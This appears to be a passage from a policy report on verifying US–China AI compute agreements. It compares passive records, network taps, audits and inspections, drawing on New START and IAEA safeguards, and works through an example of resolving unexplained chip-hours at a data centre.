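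A total can still expose a customer if someone compares it with an earlier one. *Differential privacy*, which Tlaie and Farrell recommend for such reports, adds random noise to each published figure. Suppose no customer of the example site uses more than 5,000 chip-hours in a fortnight, and the operator draws the noise from the Laplace distribution (a standard bell-like curve) with a scale of 5,000. A given customer's use of the site would then change the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most 2.7. The figure would be within 15,000 chip-hours of the truth 95% of the time, an error of less than 2% of the roughly 840,000 chip-hours that the site uses for customers each fortnight.

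The protection weakens with each new figure, and after six fortnightly figures the factor could be as high as about 400. Noise would also prevent the ledger from adding up exactly, and an operator that generated its own noise could use it to hide a gap. The analysts therefore need the exact figures, though the noisy ones are suitable for publication.

Any reporting delay has to be shorter than the violation it might conceal. If the parties delayed all reports by 90 days, the example site's large run would cross the threshold and finish before anyone outside the site learned that it had begun. A better arrangement would delay only the public totals and give the analysts current figures.

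Tlaie and Farrell prefer **on-site reading** for outside evaluations because the owner keeps control of its material. They considered it impractical in 2025, since no international body had the authority to require it and states would fear espionage. A reader can also memorise a short secret, such as the one change that makes a training method work.

**Two-party approval** gives the operator's government a veto. To stop the government from blocking every awkward request, the treaty could require that each refusal be recorded and that repeated refusals go to a third party for a decision.

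### Test results too dangerous to circulate

Governments have begun to agree on how to handle hazardous test material. Under ISED's guidance, part of a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, testers should withhold questions and answers about making weapons or conducting cyberattacks. They can share this material with carefully vetted people who need it for a legitimate purpose. Everyone else can learn how the testers made and validated the dataset, and perhaps see some invented examples.

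ISED treats jailbreaks, methods that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, in a similar way. It suggests that testers could send the details securely to the model's developer or to government institutes such as the Network's members. It does not specify the channel or what the recipients may do with the material. China is not a member of the Network, so an agreement between the United States and China would need its own arrangement.

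That arrangement should probably be more restrictive. A developer can use the details of a jailbreak to repair its model, but a rival state could use them to attack the model before the repair. The developer should therefore receive the full method at once, while the oversight body receives only the score, a danger rating and a hash of the report. After the developer reports a fix, the secure environment can rerun the attack and report whether it still works.

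Test questions, by contrast, must be hidden from the developer. ISED considers impartial outside organisations well suited to holding them. The secure environment could then bring the questions and the model together, as the protected hardware of Schnabl and colleagues does.

### Conversations that nobody kept

All of these protections depend on the record existing. Under a zero data retention contract, the operator has no conversation to bring into the secure environment. OpenAI promises zero data retention to eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

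AI companies already face a version of this problem when they look for misuse. OpenAI says some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but its earlier safety systems for customers whose data it doesn't retain examined each interaction separately. Anthropic responded to this problem by requiring business customers to accept 30-day data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It has since announced a softer rule that would let them keep the data on their own servers or with approved cloud companies. Thirty days would be too short for an oversight body that asks questions months later.

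In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports that conversations stay either on the customer's own systems or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with a key that the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across them, such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards, and sends OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity. OpenAI's staff do not see the text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, points out that OpenAI then has only the alert, while the evidence stays with the customer.

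A treaty could build on this by requiring the operator to commit to a hash of each conversation while the customer keeps the text. If the oversight body later picked that hash, the customer would supply the text to the secure environment, and a missing or altered text would count as a failed check. But customers have not signed the treaty. Some would lose their files or be in countries that refuse to cooperate, and a customer working with a dishonest operator could delete the evidence at the operator's request.

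The oversight body could instead check a random sample while the operator is still processing the requests, before it deletes anything. This would respect the promise more closely, but inspectors would lose one of the main advantages of keeping records, which is being able to re-examine them later with newer software. Cankaya wants inspectors to have this ability because a cheat would then have to anticipate methods that do not exist yet.

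An operator might also falsely claim to have kept nothing. Radar Digital's *OpenRouter removes ZDR badge from 125 endpoints after leaks* (2026) reports that researchers used about 2 million prompts to test services advertising zero retention. They found that some prompts reached third parties and that supposedly protected data was accessible. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many AI providers, removed its zero-retention label from 125 of its connections and shut off three providers.

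Independent checks are starting to appear. *Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a scheme in which a security firm inspects a provider's code and infrastructure, tests how it handles live traffic and publishes the findings before the provider can use the label. Three providers had begun audits by late November. An oversight body could require a similar audit before it accepted that a record did not exist.

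In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and what people told it to do. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memo also covers whether companies can justify zero data retention. The memo creates no new legal duty and does not require any particular way of keeping records, but a company that deletes everything may now have to explain why.

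How much the missing conversations matter depends on the treaty's rule. Suppose half of the example site's customer work fell under zero-retention contracts. That would be 2.7 million chip-hours, enough for about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or 8% of the notification threshold. The oversight body could tolerate that gap if it were looking only for large training runs.

Under a 15% cap on capability work, the same 2.7 million chip-hours would be a third of the operator's allowance. The treaty could count unretained work towards the cap unless the customer kept the text and was willing to supply it for checks. Hospitals and banks could still buy privacy, but an operator could no longer use their contracts to hide its own research without using up part of its allowance.

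## From passive verification to intrusive audit

An operator's records will have some gaps however well the parties design the log. The oversight body then has to accept them or ask for more, and the agreement determines what it may ask for. Under *passive verification*, it checks records and signals that arrive routinely, and may not enter the site or ask for more. Under *intrusive audit*, it may demand access to premises, staff, code, model weights or raw records.

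### Six measures compared

| Measure | Coverage | Delay | Main cost | Secrets exposed | Violations it catches best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine attested reports | Every enrolled chip | About a day | Low, because the software exists | Chip identities and rough locations | Swapped chips and altered firmware |
| External sensors | Whatever passes the sensor | Seconds to days | About 2% of the site's cost or less, for network taps | Timing and volume of work | Work that does not match its label |
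| Sampled recomputation | Any record the operator committed to | Weeks or months | A secure facility, and about one rerun per record | Contents, but only inside the facility | False records of declared jobs |
| Interviews | Whatever staff know, including about other sites | Days or weeks | Staff time and protection for witnesses | Anything a witness mentions | Hidden projects and deliberate mislabelling |
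| Code review | The programs that reviewers see | Weeks | Scarce experts | Training methods | Jobs with a disguised purpose |
| Short-notice inspection | One site per visit | Hours or days | Travel and disruption | Layout, equipment and anything in view | Unlisted chips, cables and rooms |

Attested reports and external sensors are passive once running, while interviews, code review and inspections are intrusive. Sampled recomputation is in between, because the oversight body asks for contents but receives only an agreed answer.

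Even sensors blur the line between passive verification and intrusive audit. Before a network tap can send any hashes, engineers have to enter the building, trace the cables and install the device, and they have to return when it breaks. A power monitor also needs reference recordings made under inspectors' supervision. Both sides will worry that the visitors might leave something else behind. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a LessWrong post, reports from a discussion among researchers that monitoring equipment must not give a great power's hackers a new way in.

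*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) classifies ten methods by the access they need. "National technical means", such as satellites, need little or no access from the suspected state. A second group needs that state's approval, and a third needs rules about the hardware itself. A network tap depends on access under this scheme, even though it works passively once installed. Negotiators can use the scheme to see which methods a state can block by refusing.

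An agreement signed soon would probably begin with many on-site inspections, and could replace some of them with remote checks as sensors improved. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most other methods need years of research. They argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

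### Missile telemetry and inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over missiles, which broadcast telemetry about their own performance during test flights. Under the 1991 START treaty, each side gave the other tapes of these broadcasts, as the *START Treaty Telemetry Protocol* (US Department of State) sets out. The separate *START Treaty Inspection Protocol* (US Department of State) covers both inspections and continuous monitoring, so the negotiators treated the two as parts of one system.

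New START, which took effect in February 2011, kept the exchange of telemetry but narrowed it. The treaty's telemetry annex, published by the US Department of Defense, works as follows:

1. A joint commission agrees how much telemetry each side will provide.
2. The launching state chooses which launches it might share. It may not encrypt the telemetry from those launches or block access to the signal. For all its other launches, it may hide the telemetry however it likes.
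3. It hands over the recording, a summary and the information needed to decode it. The summary has to identify any period with a missing or poor recording and, where possible, explain it.
4. If the recipient finds the recording incomplete or unreadable, it sends a notification.
5. The launching state replies with an explanation or a replacement.

The annex also requires each side to demonstrate its playback equipment, offer to sell it to the other and train up to 14 of the other side's staff to use it. An AI agreement would have to settle similar practical matters for compute logs, because a hash is useless to inspectors whose software reads the fields in a different order.

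The Daily Signal, a conservative US outlet, complained that New START had reduced telemetry from a means of verification to a gesture of openness. The treaty provided for exchanges of telemetry from up to five launches a year, but for 2011 the two sides agreed on one launch each. The outlet's description is fair, but New START did not limit the development of new missile types, so neither side needed telemetry to check compliance.

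The two sides relied on inspections for that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, they exchanged a database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, and used inspections to confirm its contents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reports that a US negotiator told the Senate each side would know the other could uncover differences between its declarations and reality. In AI oversight, an operator's compute log is the equivalent of the database.

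New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compares this with 28 a year under START. New START covered 35 sites in Russia, down from 70 in four countries under START. If every inspection went to a different site, a site's chance of being visited in a given year rose from 40% to 51%. Supporters' figure of almost twice as many inspections per site counts each visit to a deployed base as two, because inspectors could verify in one visit what had previously taken two.

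Both sides used these rights often. By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had conducted 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. But inspection rights last only as long as both states want them to. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty's five-year extension ran out in February 2026.

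### Seals, cameras and nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, combines inspections with equipment that monitors sites between visits. Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, explains that the purpose is "continuity of knowledge". If inspectors have counted the fuel in a store and the equipment shows that nobody has opened the store since, they do not have to count the fuel again. Cameras and radiation detectors can also monitor operations that take weeks, such as refuelling a reactor. Some equipment sends its data to the IAEA in real time, and inspectors collect the rest on site.

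Each device covers a weakness in another. The IAEA can rely on occasional still pictures in a storage facility because moving the material requires a crane, which would be hard to miss. Cameras cannot detect radiation, so the agency adds detectors that can. Inspectors can seal a container with a fibre-optic cable. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, leaving a pattern of light that inspectors photograph and check again on their next visit. *IAEA Safeguards* also describes electronic seals, which send pulses of light around a loop of fibre and record the time of every opening. Inspectors can read these seals remotely.

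Even these devices need the host's consent. ESARDA's *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), a volume from the European association for safeguards research, describes an agreement under which the IAEA may apply seals only where detailed supplementary arrangements provide for them. An AI agreement that mentioned "monitoring equipment" without listing the racks and cables could lead to years of argument.

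In 2014 the IAEA conducted more than 2,700 inspections and design checks and had more than 23,000 seals in place, but it made only 78 visits under the *additional protocols*, agreements that give inspectors wider access (IAEA, 2015). The regular safeguards budget was €131 million, a small fraction of the $9.3 billion that Colossus 1 cost, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to inspecting AI sites.

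Passive monitoring depends on the host state's cooperation, as Iran showed in 2021 when it suspended its additional protocol, under which inspectors could make unannounced visits. The cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings. IranWire reports that it threatened to erase them after three months unless the United States lifted sanctions. That September, Iran and the IAEA agreed that the agency could service the cameras and install new memory cards, according to UN News' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021).

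Cankaya's network taps have a similar weakness, because the oversight body holds only hashes, and a government could order the operator to delete the contents. The parties should therefore agree in advance how to treat a mass deletion.

### What carries over to AI

Inspectors can check AI chips against a declared list much as they check missiles. The New START sequence of notification and reply is also easy to adapt, because compute logs will often be incomplete for innocent reasons.

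A one-terabyte model can cross a 400-gigabit-per-second link in about 20 seconds, without the heavy equipment needed to move a missile. An operator can stop a forbidden job and delete its files before inspectors get past the gate. If the disk is properly overwritten, it keeps no trace of those files, unlike enriched uranium, which can leave particles that a laboratory may find long afterwards. A state can destroy a missile in front of witnesses, but it cannot show that it has destroyed every copy of a model.

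Selective sharing is also more dangerous for AI than for missiles. When Russia withheld telemetry from a missile test, the United States could still detect the launch with its own satellites and radar. A training run in an unlisted building may produce no such outward sign.

These differences suggest using inspections to check things that are slow to move, such as chips, cables, power supplies and staff, and using records to check work that can vanish in seconds. These records, such as hashes or power readings, need to leave the site as the work happens.

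*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of what AI negotiators can learn from nuclear treaties, concludes that preparation could make the foreseeable verification problems no harder than those that nuclear inspectors managed. States would first need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need an early verification system whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will.

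### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. A higher level means the auditor can be more confident in the conclusion, not that the company is safer. The paper's cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Access and duration | Cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of a model, with some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
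| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' workings, samples of logs, compute allocation records and interviews | $1 million or more | Carelessness and cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, detailed compute accounts and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment and altered chips |
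| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | Evasion methods that the system's designers did not foresee |

At the example site, an auditor at level 2 could examine the ledger but would have to assume that the operator was not actively lying. The auditor would need level 3 to conclude that no undisclosed run had exceeded the threshold, and would still have to assume that the monitoring equipment worked as intended. Level 4 drops this assumption. Brundage and colleagues call level 4 "treaty-grade" and suggest it for checking an agreement between the United States and China.

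Level 4 includes the strongest records in the scheme, with hardware attestation and cryptographic logs throughout. Because even these records are not enough on their own, it adds surprise inspections, destructive tests on sample chips, and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted computation. The audit teams share no equipment or software, so one compromised tool cannot distort every team's findings.

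In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4, which they considered infeasible at the time, by late 2027, if large investments began soon. They called these dates uncertain. They also warned that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and at level 3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. Six American companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but those auditors will not meet this condition if the companies pay them.

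Auditors can also be right about what they examined but wrong about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In "portfolio blindness", auditors check a well-behaved public model and miss a riskier one in internal use. In "configuration drift", the company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change, with checks once or twice a year for a company's management, at each major training run or release, and continuously for the behaviour of systems in use. A certificate would lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer held, a rule New START's inspectors did not need because missiles change slowly.

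### What the United States and China might accept

Talks between the US and China, which grew out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, are at an early stage. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about access, verification and security could disrupt them. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would not by itself verify anything.

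*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that somebody can check. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Roughly, the first relies on people with authority to examine an operator, the second on cryptographic evidence, and the third on equipment at the computing site. To check the example site's inference records, auditors could read a sample, the operator could supply zero-knowledge proofs, or taps could record the traffic so that the inference could be rerun later.

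Shih and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both states will take more research, testing, and work with public authorities and companies. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust.

Methods that reveal only the result of a check may meet the least resistance, because they have support in both China and the United States. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, favours privacy-preserving cryptographic methods for a similar reason.

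Inspections are also conceivable. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the IAEA already inspects China's civil nuclear sector under treaty, alongside Chinese regulators. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because inspecting a civil reactor reveals much less about a country's strategic position than inspecting its best AI laboratory would.

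### Following up the missing chip-hours

The example site's ledger left 1.08 million chip-hours unexplained. The oversight body could usually ask about the gap, record the answer and take no further action, but the gap matters if a declared run finished close to the threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose trustworthy counters have established that the site's large run used 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Continuing it for another 10^24 FLOP would reach the threshold. Even with 8-bit numbers at the chips' theoretical top speed, this would take:

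10^24 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 139,000 chip-hours

The oversight body can therefore close the matter once fewer than 139,000 chip-hours remain unverified, regardless of what the chips did during those hours. Scher and Thiergart describe the same argument on a larger scale, in which a data centre shows that it has too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation. The results below are invented.

| Step | Demand | Result | Chip-hours in doubt | What would close the matter |
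|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Which chips, which dates and why | Broken chips explain 620,000, and rack power readings agree | 460,000 | Confirmed explanations for all but 139,000 |
| Corrected log | An entry for every remaining chip-hour | The operator lists tests of newly installed racks | 460,000 | Entries that match hashes sent at the time |
| Sampled records | Reproduce the work in 20 random chip-hours | 14 succeed; 6 have no stored data, all from three racks | Up to about 210,000 | All 20 succeed |
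| Inspection | Access to the three racks and their technicians | Evidence of testing for all but 20,000 of the racks' chip-hours | Up to about 80,000 | Physical evidence that brings the total below 139,000 |
| Finding | None | No violation found; a small gap remains on record | Up to about 80,000 | The finding itself, unless new evidence appears |

**Query.** The operator can give its first answer with little effort and without disclosing much. Missing attestation reports would not prove that the chips were broken, so the oversight body relies on rack power readings, which show that the chips drew no current.

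To correct a log, the operator adds new entries marked as corrections and leaves the original entries and their hashes unchanged. The oversight body should welcome the corrections but not yet count the hours as explained, because the operator wrote the new entries after it knew the question and had not committed to their contents beforehand.

**Sampled records.** To hide a violation, the operator would have to falsify at least 139,000 of the 460,000 corrected chip-hours, or 30%. Nine random checks would then find at least one false record about 96% of the time. The oversight body asks for 20 checks to allow for faults. Six fail, all from three racks that account for 150,000 chip-hours. The other 14 pass, so at 95% confidence, at most 60,000 of the remaining 310,000 chip-hours are false. As many as 210,000 chip-hours are therefore in doubt, which is more than the 139,000 needed to hide a violation,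 so the matter stays open.

Inspectors arrive at short notice, compare the chips and seals with the list, and look for unlisted cables. They interview the technicians separately and have the racks' surviving disks examined in the secure evaluation environment. The operator has had weeks to tamper with those disks, so the inspectors check their contents against power readings sent off-site at the time. The evidence supports the operator's account for 130,000 of the 150,000 chip-hours.

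The 80,000 chip-hours still in doubt could have supplied at most 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, too little to push the large run over the threshold. The oversight body reports that it found no violation at this site and records the remaining gap. It could not have reported "no violation" if the disks had held a later version of the large run's model.

The operator might also refuse inspectors access. Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing an "adverse inference" when a company denies access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. If a state refuses, the oversight body should probably report that it could not verify compliance, which is a serious finding but does not accuse the state of an unproven violation.

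All five steps need deadlines, because an operator that could delay an inquiry for three months would have time for another large run.

### Whether records are enough without inspections

Passive records may be enough to build confidence. They arrive often, cost little and expose few secrets, and they can prevent a state from mistaking a routine expansion for a secret project. The United States and Russia exchanged missile telemetry even though no limit in New START depended on it. If Washington and Beijing began by exchanging fortnightly chip-hour totals from a few sites of their own choosing, neither would have to admit inspectors, and their engineers would learn whether the formats, clocks and hashes worked. This approach also fits the advice in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* to start with an incomplete system.

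The objection is that such records certify only what the operator chose to connect. If the example site had a second hall with 5,000 unlisted chips and its own power supply, every report from the first hall could still be accurate. Records from connected chips, however many, cannot show that no other chips exist, and Harack and colleagues list proving a negative among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

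How much this matters depends on what a state could gain by cheating. Under an exchange meant only to build confidence, a hidden hall would be embarrassing, but the other side would have given up nothing in return for the reports. Under a pause, a hidden hall could be decisive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development. They make verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other. The agreement would restrict some research as well as large training runs, and research may leave even less trace in compute records.

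A binding cap or pause therefore needs inspection rights from the beginning, even if daily verification relies mostly on passive records, because a state that is already cheating has good reason to refuse them later. The rights also have to extend beyond declared sites, since inspectors who may visit only the buildings on the operator's list will never see one that was left off. A whistleblower's report, an unexplained purchase of chips or an unusual power connection should be enough to justify a request to visit an undeclared site.
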